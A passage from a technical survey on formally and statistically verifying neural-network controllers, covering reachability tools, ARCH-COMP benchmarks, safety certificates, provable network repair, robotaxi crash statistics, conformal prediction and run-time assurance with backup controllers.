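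The exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated to compute, so most tools compute larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets include no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period analyzed. If they do include unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach those states.

A one-dimensional example shows how easily these sets become too large. The state x starts between −1 and 1, and the next state is

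x′ = 0.5x + u, with u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

Suppose the next state is 0.5x + u, where x is the current state, between −1 and 1, and u is the network's output. The network always outputs −0.5x, so the next state is always exactly 0. An interval calculation bounds 0.5x and u separately, each by [−0.5, 0.5], and adds the two intervals to get [−1, 1]. Every later step gives [−1, 1] again. A better network verifier would not help, because both intervals are already exact. The result is loose because adding the intervals ignores that u depends on x and always cancels 0.5x.

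A zonotope keeps most of that dependence. With the parallelogram around each ReLU, the terms in x cancel and the next state lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Splitting the range of x at zero removes the remaining error, because the network computes u = −0.5x on both sides of the split, which gives x′ = 0.

Losing the dependence between x and u can also make the computed range grow while the true state shrinks. If the plant is x′ = x + u with the same network, the state halves at every step, but the interval calculation multiplies its limits by 1.5. After 20 steps, the computed range is about −3,325 to 3,325, although the true state is within a millionth of zero.

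Akinwande and colleagues preserve the dependence by writing out all the steps of a run as one large computation, with linear bounds on both the plant's equations and the neurons. Bound propagation can then trace the final state back to the starting state, and branch and bound can split a neuron or the state in the middle of a run. Their tool, CLIPPER, produced results for ten of 12 discrete-time test problems, and the next best tool, CORA, for eight. But CLIPPER reports each set of states as a box aligned with the axes. When a vehicle turns, the set of its possible states turns too, and the box around it includes more states that the vehicle can't reach at every step. This is probably why CLIPPER took 79 seconds on a problem with a turning vehicle, compared with 13 for CORA.

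A tool that works in discrete time checks the system only at the end of each step, so CLIPPER's test and Bak and Tran's model would both miss a collision that happened between two steps.

### What the competition tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives the time each tool took to prove six of the specifications. A dash means the tool reported no proof, even for a smaller starting set.

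| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | 10 s, smaller starting set |
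| Cart balances a pole | 227 s, smaller starting set | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | – | – | – | 7 s, smaller starting set |

The two robot controllers do the same job, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times faster. Training with verification in mind can therefore speed up the verification of whole systems as well as single networks.

The starting set matters just as much. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor only after cutting the set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. For the cart, CORA shrank every dimension of the starting set to 40 percent of its original width. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so any imprecision passes through the loop 500 times.

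No tool proved the docking specification for the full starting set. The organisers attribute the difficulty to the specification's speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but the set CORA computed grew very rapidly, much like the interval in the example.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Tools that verify a network on its own can handle far larger networks, but they check only one run on a small set of inputs. A closed-loop tool has to feed its own overestimates back into the network at every step.

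Even a successful proof depends on details of the model. In the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with an advisory. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified safety when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot picks the worst. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that a controller meets its specification when it acts 20 times a second. Another tool, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

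The 2025 round used the same 12 benchmarks and had a fifth tool, NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as before. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Safety without a time limit

The braking-car proof covers five seconds. Extending it would take more steps and lose more precision, and no finite number of steps would cover driving with no time limit. A certificate reduces safety at all times to a condition on a single step.

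One kind of certificate is a barrier function, a formula that is at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state. If no step can raise its value from zero or below to above zero, the system can never become unsafe. Another kind, a Lyapunov function, is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, the system approaches the target. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also lists contraction metrics, which show that neighbouring trajectories converge.

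For the plant x′ = x + u, the function V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a Lyapunov function. It equals the distance of x from zero, which halves at every step. This proves that x never moves further from zero and converges to it, whereas the interval calculation could not even show that x stays below 3,000 for 20 steps.

For harder systems, nobody may know a suitable formula for the certificate V, so researchers train a second, small neural network to serve as V. They need not trust the training, because a verifier can check the one-step condition afterwards, and they can add any counterexample to the training data. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of the leading verifiers for control problems. The condition is demanding because it has to hold for every state in a region, and a system may still be safe if training finds no certificate.

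### Splitting the proof between network and program

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits verification into two proofs. One shows that the network has some property, and the other shows that the system is safe with any controller that has this property. The second proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it can use ordinary mathematics about motion and time.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, demonstrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind can change by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The system proof requires one property of the network. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

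|c + 2s − r| < 1.25

The number 1.25 comes from the motion of the car. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one, which takes it from position p to 2p − q, where q is its previous position. Steering adds c and the wind adds at most 1. Replacing the true positions with sensor readings adds an error of at most 0.75, because the current reading counts twice and the previous one once. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, the distance to the edge of the road. If the car has been on the road for two steps, it will be on the road at the next step and, by induction, at every later one.

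It remains to prove the inequality for the actual network, which ordinary verifiers can do. But the network uses rescaled numbers, in which −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375. This translation makes it difficult to connect the two proofs, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. In their language, Vehicle, an engineer writes the property once, in metres. The software turns it into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs people write with its help. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the combined proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. After a repair, engineers would have to redo only the network's half of the proof.

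Vehicle originally exported its results to one theorem prover, Agda. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four. In Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. Their model of the device uses differential equations, so the proof also covers the time between steps.

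These guarantees are stronger than any in ARCH-COMP, but a person has to find the property that links the two halves. The car is a toy example, as its creators acknowledge. The theorem prover's result also depends on the verifier's answer being correct, and the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact.

### When the input is a picture

The inequality for the car works because its inputs are distances. For a taxiing aircraft, the corresponding property would be "for every image taken 2 metres left of the centreline, the network's estimate is close to 2 metres left". There is no formula for that set of images, because they depend on the light, the weather, the state of the paint and everything else in view. The Vehicle paper therefore says that the method does not easily apply to computer vision.

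Boeing's experimental taxiing network, TaxiNet, has become the standard test case for ways around this. It is the full-sized counterpart of TinyTaxiNet, with 24 layers and colour input images of 360 by 200 pixels. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Later studies often use looser limits, such as 8 or 10 metres, so a proof that "the taxiing system is safe" may prove much less than Boeing required.

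One approach is to work out what the network must do for the whole system to be safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the worst case, in which TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and generates assumptions about the estimates under which the aircraft stays safe. These assumptions give engineers precise requirements for the network, but the method cannot be used to determine how dangerous it is if the network sometimes fails to meet them.

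In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided positions into five classes and headings into three, then counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 of them. TaxiNet recognised this in 67.5% of those images, but estimated that the aircraft was pointing left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%.

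The analysis then treats the network's response to each camera image as random, with known probabilities. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the published tables and control rules imply that it continues straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and turns left with probability 0.12. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines such steps to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and a larger network would not make it slower because the tables would stay the same size.

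That probability is exact for the model, but how well it applies to a real aircraft depends on how well the images represent what the camera will see. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of the conditions the camera will encounter and that those conditions will not change. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could do so for only four steps within two hours.

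The dice model also assumes that, given the aircraft's position and heading, each error is independent of earlier ones. But on a dark evening every image is dark, which makes errors more likely throughout the run. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, therefore made separate probability tables for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading class was right for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and pointing straight along it. This was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A single table for all images gave 0.307, which is about ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

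Watson and colleagues also provide a rule for changing conditions. If the chance of failure in every period is at most ε, whatever the lighting, then the chance of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule needs a limit on the possible states that holds at the start and end of each period, so it is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning with probabilities. ε has to be small for the bound to be useful over many periods. If ε is 1%, the bound after 50 periods is 39%.

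Someone still has to list the conditions and collect images for each. If the list contains only "bright" and "dark", the result does not cover a wet runway that reflects the sun. TaxiNet is also an unusually easy case, because instruments can measure an aircraft's true position and heading. For a pedestrian detector, the true answer is a human judgement, so a table of its errors would depend on how the people labelling the images defined "pedestrian".

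## Repairs that come with a proof

When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can add it to the training data and retrain the network, or they can fine-tune the network by training it further on a small set of failing inputs. Retraining an image classifier can take weeks, and the original data may no longer exist. Fine-tuning is quicker but often causes errors on inputs the network used to handle correctly. Neither method guarantees that the original failure is fixed.

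Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, instead calculate new weights directly from the specification. They define a repair of a network with weights θ as a set of weights θ′ that makes the network meet the specification. The repair is minimal if no other repair has a smaller |θ′ − θ|, measured for example as the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. The specification lists single inputs or regions with flat sides, such as boxes and triangles, and sets linear limits on the outputs for each. One of their failing inputs is a photograph of a fox squirrel that a classifier labeled a sea lion with 99% confidence. The specification for that photograph requires "fox squirrel" to score higher than every other label.

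### Repairing the output weights

The two-neuron network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂ has a maximum output of 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a new requirement limits y to 1.5 everywhere, and a repair may change only the two output weights a and b in

y = a·h₁ + b·h₂

The neurons switch on and off along the diagonals of the input square, which divide it into four triangles. The network is linear on each triangle, so its output there is largest at a corner. If the output is within the limit at every corner, it is within the limit on the whole square. The triangles' corners are the centre and the four corners of the square. The output is 2a at (1, 1), 2b at (1, −1) and 0 at the other three. The requirement is therefore equivalent to 2a ≤ 1.5 and 2b ≤ 1.5, and the smallest repair lowers both weights from 1 to 0.75.

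This repair needs no further verification, but it cuts every positive output by a quarter, including those already within the limit. At (0.5, 0), for example, the output falls from 1 to 0.75. An engineer could also require y(0.5, 0) to stay at 1, but that means a + b = 2, which contradicts the other two constraints, so no change to the output weights alone can meet all three.

"Smallest" also refers to the change in the weights, not in the network's behaviour. If the repair may add a constant to the output, subtracting 0.5 everywhere is another solution with the same total change of 0.5. That repair would also lower the output from 0 to −0.5 in the triangle where both neurons are inactive.

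### Repairing an inner layer

Output weights are easy to repair because the values they multiply stay fixed. A weight in an inner layer affects both a neuron's value and the point at which the neuron switches off. If w is the first neuron's weight on x₁, then at the input (−0.5, 0.8) the neuron computes ReLU(0.8 − 0.5w), which falls as w rises from 1 to 1.6 and then stays at zero. A linear program cannot express that bend, so the solver has to determine whether each neuron is on or off for each input, and the same choices make verification hard. Repairing even a single layer exactly is NP-hard. An earlier exact method ran for days on an ACAS Xu network and could handle only three inputs.

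Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network so that, for any given input, the output depends linearly on the changes made by the repair. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The second computes the values, and the repair changes only one layer of this copy. The borders between linear regions therefore stay where they were, so limits on the output at a region's corners still cover the whole region. A linear program finds the smallest repair of the chosen layer or proves that no repair of that layer exists. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the second copy uses the tangent at the first copy's value, but the method then works only for individual inputs, not whole regions.

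Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that the repaired function can have jumps. Suppose a repair lowers w from 1 to 0.5 in the second copy. The first copy still switches the neuron on at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so close to (−1, 1) the neuron's value is 0 on one side of the line and about 0.5 on the other. In a steering controller, such a jump could be worse than the original error.

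The method handled fairly large networks when the specification was a list of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair an image classifier with 727,626 weights on 752 photographs, changing a single layer in each attempt. They found repairs in seven of ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. Specifications that cover whole regions of inputs are harder because the method has to list every piece of the region on which the network is linear, which was practical only in one or two dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of its input space, in 21 seconds. These slices have no volume in five dimensions, so a real encounter would almost never lie exactly on one.

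### Keeping the network's structure

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids the second copy. Its tool, APRNN, changes the weights of one layer and the constants added in that layer and all later ones. It keeps the problem linear by adding constraints that hold each neuron in a chosen state, active or inactive. Any solution is an ordinary network of the original size, without jumps in its output. But the constraints exclude repairs that need a neuron to switch state, so a repair may exist even when the linear program has no solution.

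Keeping the output within limits at the corners of a region does not guarantee that it stays within them inside the region if the network is nonlinear there. In one of the paper's examples, the output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. After a repair of the two endpoints, the output is 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, but 0.532 at 2. APRNN therefore first adjusts the network until it is linear on the whole region, then repairs the corners. This avoids having to list the network's linear regions, but users must split large regions into small pieces. If the whole square of the two-neuron example were one region, the repaired y would have to follow a single linear formula throughout.

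Tao and colleagues cut the ACAS Xu input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired a network in 102 seconds, so that five safety properties hold for every input the properties cover. This is a far stronger guarantee than one that covers only ten flat slices. However, Katz and colleagues judged violations of one of the five properties acceptable, so part of the repair removed behaviour that was not a fault. All five properties concern single advisories, so the repair does not rule out the near collisions that Bak and Tran found.

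Another experiment shows how easily people can misread what a repaired region contains. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8, rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees, and repaired the network on the region spanned by each set of seven. The repair took 59 seconds in 784 dimensions. Such a region contains blends of the rotated images, and blending an 8 turned by 10 degrees with one turned by 20 gives two overlaid 8s, not an 8 turned by 15. Accuracy on the same digits rotated in steps of one degree rose from 36% to 99%, but the proof does not cover those images.

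APRNN scales much further for lists of single images. It repaired a classifier with 143.7 million weights on 50 photographs in about an hour. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, gives the same kind of guarantee for transformers that classify images.

A newer approach adapts bound propagation. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) writes the bounds on the output as formulas in the new weights, then searches for weights whose bounds meet the specification. The method was used to make image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, locally robust. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds to keep a person's sensitive attributes from changing the network's decision. It reports that the repair generalised to at most 93% of the input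 space.

### Adding a patch

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the output in one linear region. Their example has two neurons, with sums z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, and output y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and y must lie between 0 and 2. The output violates this requirement only in the region where both neurons are active. There, y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1).

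The patch has two parts. A linear correction p brings the output within the limits at every corner of the region, and a linear program chooses p so that its largest value is as small as possible. A support network g equals 1 on the region and drops steeply to 0 outside it. As long as p stays between −1 and 1, the term to add to the output is

ReLU(p + g − 1) − ReLU(−p + g − 1)

Inside the region g is 1 and the expression equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs are inactive and the patch adds nothing.

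The paper gives the correction as −½x₁ − ½x₂. This lowers the output to 2 at (1, 1), but it also lowers the output from 0 to −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4), which violates the lower limit. The linear program includes a constraint for that corner, so it could not have produced this correction. The correction 0.25 − 1.25x₁ satisfies the limits at all four corners.

Fu and Li prove that if g is steep enough, regions that do not touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it. Neither Sotoudeh and Thakur's method nor APRNN guarantees this. In the first example, a patch might still change the output at (0.5, 0), because that point shares a triangle with (1, 1), where the original network breaks the limit of 1.5.

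Tao and colleagues found cases in which REASSURE returns a wrong network. For example, the tool does not detect when two inputs in the same linear region need incompatible corrections. Patches also make networks much larger. After repairs to 500 regions, a digit classifier had grown from 150,210 weights to 318 million (about 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes per weight) and took a minute per image.

The same team also tried a lookup table that stores the failing inputs and overrides the network's answers on them. It meets any specification for a list of inputs, has no side effects and takes less than a second to build, but it fixes no other inputs. After repairs on 100 foggy digits, neither the table nor REASSURE's patches improved accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits, while APRNN did. A proof for a list of inputs is therefore worth little by itself, because the value of such a repair lies in how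 it generalises to similar inputs, and none of these methods guarantees that.

### How hard repair is in general

Wurm also studies repair that isn't restricted to one layer. The problem is to decide whether changing at most k weights, within permitted values, can make the network meet its specification for every input in a region. This is at least as hard as verification, because when k = 0 the problem is to verify the original network.

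Wurm proves two upper bounds on the complexity of repair. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid of values, repair is in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP and the same class as the search for certain backdoors. If the weights can be any real numbers, repair is in ∃∀ℝ, because unknowns then multiply each other, as they do when verifying a network against memory faults. Wurm conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in both classes, but nobody has proved this. The linear-programming methods are fast because they solve narrower problems. Even so, the running time of Sotoudeh and Thakur's method grows with the number of corners, which can be exponential in the size of the network.

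The distinction between grid and real values matters because repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round. Minimal repairs often lie exactly on the limit, as the two-neuron network does at (1, 1). Rounding does not affect that network because its weight of 0.75 has an exact binary form. With a limit of 1.2, however, the weights would be 0.6, which becomes about 0.60000002 in 32-bit floating point, and the repaired network would violate its specification. Engineers can avoid this by setting a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 1.19.

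### Removing one skill and keeping another

Developers also edit networks to remove a dangerous capability without harming useful ones, and they normally check the result with test prompts. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, instead prove that after an edit, the output for the removed capability stays at or below zero throughout one region of inputs, so the capability is gone there. They also prove that the output for a useful capability keeps the right sign in other regions.

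The networks are tiny, and the smallest has two inputs and 16 hidden neurons. An exact solver could handle a transformer that represents each token by eight numbers, and the proof covers every possible token sequence together with small changes to those numbers. The largest model is a two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per token. Uddin and colleagues used the bound-propagation method CROWN on it to certify removal for changes up to a radius of 0.0091 and two preservation claims up to 0.0079 and 0.0098. Attacks broke the three claims at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, so the true limit for each claim lies between its certified radius and the radius at which the attack succeeded. Replacing one token with another moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal, so the proof does not cover a reworded prompt.

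Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of tests can certify removal. Between any finite set of test inputs there is a gap, say from c − w to c + w along one input x. Three neurons can form a tent that fits inside it:

ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)

The tent function has height w at c and is zero outside the gap. Subtracting w/2 makes the output negative at every test input but positive near c, so the network passes all the tests and still has the skill. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not prevent this if the choices follow a fixed rule. One edit built this way passed all 40,401 tests on a grid.

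Such a network is contrived, so results from ordinary training are more informative. Among 160 trained models with four or five inputs, three passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests after an edit, although the solver found pockets of inputs on which skill A survived. None of two million further random inputs fell in these pockets, which puts their size below 1.5 millionths of the input space with 95% confidence. Random testing can thus show that a skill survives on very few inputs, which may be enough to guard against accidental failures but not against someone who deliberately searches for those inputs.

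When removing skill A, switching off only neurons that skill B does not use leaves skill B exactly as it was. Steering, which adds a constant to the neurons' sums, usually affects both skills. In a small model, strong steering reduced the certified radius for skill B from 0.0996 to 0.0656. In a transformer, no steering strength removed skill A while preserving skill B.

All these proofs need an exact rule for what counts as the skill. The experiments use rules that a program can check, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon takes judgement, and a solver can't prove anything about it until someone expresses that judgement as a formula.

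## Statistical guarantees and monitoring during operation

When a network is too large for a verifier, or nobody can write the requirement as a formula, engineers can still run the system many times and count its failures. The count can give a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, but it cannot show that the system never fails.

Suppose the system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If n trials do pass without a failure, engineers can rule out every p for which that result had less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

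(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about once in 1,000 trials. 95% confidence means that this procedure sets the limit too low in at most one case out of twenty.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the aviation limit for a function such as flight control as one failure per billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the software changes.

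### Road deaths and robotaxis

Fatal road accidents are much more common than that. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. It calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. At the time this looked out of reach. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years, and 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the distance.

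Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the required distance, but the requirement assumes no deaths. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports two fatal crashes in about the first 127 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either, but both count here because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. If each crash counts as one death, the same calculation now requires about 580 million miles in total, with no further deaths.

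Two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo's fatality rate is higher or lower than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. They are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human rate of 1.25 lies well inside that range. Zipper quotes a researcher who divided miles by deaths and found that Waymo did worse, but this calculation puts Waymo at a disadvantage. When one person dies in a collision between two cars, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars, while this calculation divides it by Waymo's miles alone.

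Waymo's director of safety research accepts that the company has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers needs about 2 billion miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

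Safety claims about more frequent events can be tested sooner. Through March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than it would expect of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. This is a 94% reduction, from 50 crashes to about three, which is too large to be explained by chance.

In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and the reduction varied widely by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Together, these results are good evidence that the cars crash less on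 the city streets where they operate. The evidence does not extend to motorways, which both comparisons leave out.

All these figures also combine many versions of the software. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the new version could be much worse than the old one. A company that updates often would then never collect enough miles. It could instead argue that an update changed very little, but that is hard to show for a neural network.

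### Conformal prediction

Counting failures gives one failure rate for the whole system, while conformal prediction gives each output a margin of error wide enough to include the true value in, say, 99% of cases.

For a network like TaxiNet, engineers collect 999 images from outside the training data for which they know the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. For each image they compute a score, here the size of the network's error, and they sort the scores. If the 990th smallest is 0.8 metres, the system from then on outputs a range that extends 0.8 metres to either side of the network's estimate.

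If a new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked. In the first 990 places, the error is at most 0.8 metres, so the range contains the true position with a probability of 99%. With n images besides the new one and an acceptable miss rate α, the margin is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works, so even a poor network gets it, but with wide ranges. Scarbro and colleagues' sets of possible positions for the taxiing aircraft rely on this reasoning.

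The 99% is an average over all the images and all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. With a particular set of 999 images, the true miss rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee also covers only one image at a time. An aircraft that takes one image per second for 16 seconds could have a miss in up to 16% of its runs. Conformal prediction also still needs a lot of data to guarantee very low miss rates, and a rate of one in a billion would require almost a billion calibration images.

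The guarantee no longer holds if the data change. For example, if nine out of ten calibration images were bright, and the error exceeds 0.8 metres in 0.5% of bright images and 5.5% of dark ones, the average miss rate is the guaranteed 1%. But an airline that flies only in the evening would have a miss rate of 5.5% with the same network and margin. If a mechanic knocks the camera so that every estimate shifts by two metres, nearly every range will miss the true position. The calculation doesn't show this because it uses only the calibration images.

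### From test scores to system risk

Safety engineers need to know how often a system fails, but developers usually measure how often a network is wrong about individual images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects the two for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the network and the ordinary code around it to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the code confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.

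The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each miss has probability m and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i)·mⁱ·(1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For m = 0.1 this comes to about 5 in 100,000, four times better than the target. The target still holds at m = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests and uses half of the gap as a tolerance for sampling error. A standard inequality then gives a test set of about 26,400 independent images. A network that misses a tenth of all signs sounds useless for safety, but in this calculation it is good enough.

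This result depends on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. They show the same sign in the same light, a fraction of a second apart. If the network always missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, the system would fail in 10% of approaches, 500 times more often than the target allows. Much weaker dependence can also make the system miss its target. If glare hides the sign throughout one approach in 1,000, the average miss rate per image rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the system fails at least five times more often than the target allows.

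Pai answers that the formula only sets requirements, which engineers must verify on realistic, dependent images. This is reasonable, but it means that passing the test on single images establishes little about the system. Engineers would have to test whole approaches, and by the 3/n rule they would need 15,000 without a missed sign.

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for learned components in general. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer then takes images that the network classifies correctly, disturbs each one at random many times and records the highest score that any wrong answer receives. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, the developer can use it to calculate the probability that a wrong answer would score highest,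 even if none did in the sample. Finally, the developer averages these probabilities over the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

Separating the choice of an acceptable risk from its measurement is sensible, because the choice is not a technical one. The measurement is less convincing, because it relies on the normal distribution to extrapolate from the disturbances the developer tried to much rarer ones. On ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count is possible, the estimates were off by less than 1%. For typing errors in a language model's input, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution, but one estimate was still 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. This accuracy would be fine for many purposes, but Levy and Perl apply the method to a car's emergency brake with a target of one failure per billion hours, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger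 than one in a billion.

Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average. Reducing this margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would require more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take over 70,000 years to process at a million images per second. The braking example contains no measured failure rate.

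The certificate also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so the calculation leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in the undisturbed image. Levy and Perl state that the certified rate no longer holds if conditions move outside those tested, and suggest that an onboard monitor should detect this and trigger a safe manoeuvre.

### Handing control to a simple backup

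In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the state of the system and switches control from the learned component to a simple backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe. The safety proof holds whatever the learned component outputs, so it does not depend on the component's size or training.

The aircraft in Pai's example taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the backup controller applies full braking, the aircraft needs 15.4²/(2 × 6) ≈ 19.8 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the restricted area ten times a second, the aircraft can travel another 1.5 metres before the next check. To ensure that the aircraft stops in time whatever the network does, the monitor must therefore trigger the brakes at a distance of at least 21.4 metres (rounded up), with some extra for the brakes' delay and for errors in the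 measured distance.

Engineers must still verify that the backup works from every state in which it might take over. On a wet surface that halves the braking force, the aircraft needs almost 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must either receive data on surface conditions or always allow for a wet surface. The switch must work even if the learned component's software crashes or uses all of the processor's time. If the learned component can regain control, the system must also stay safe through repeated switching. Verifying all this is demanding, but proofs are practical because they concern ordinary code and simple physics.

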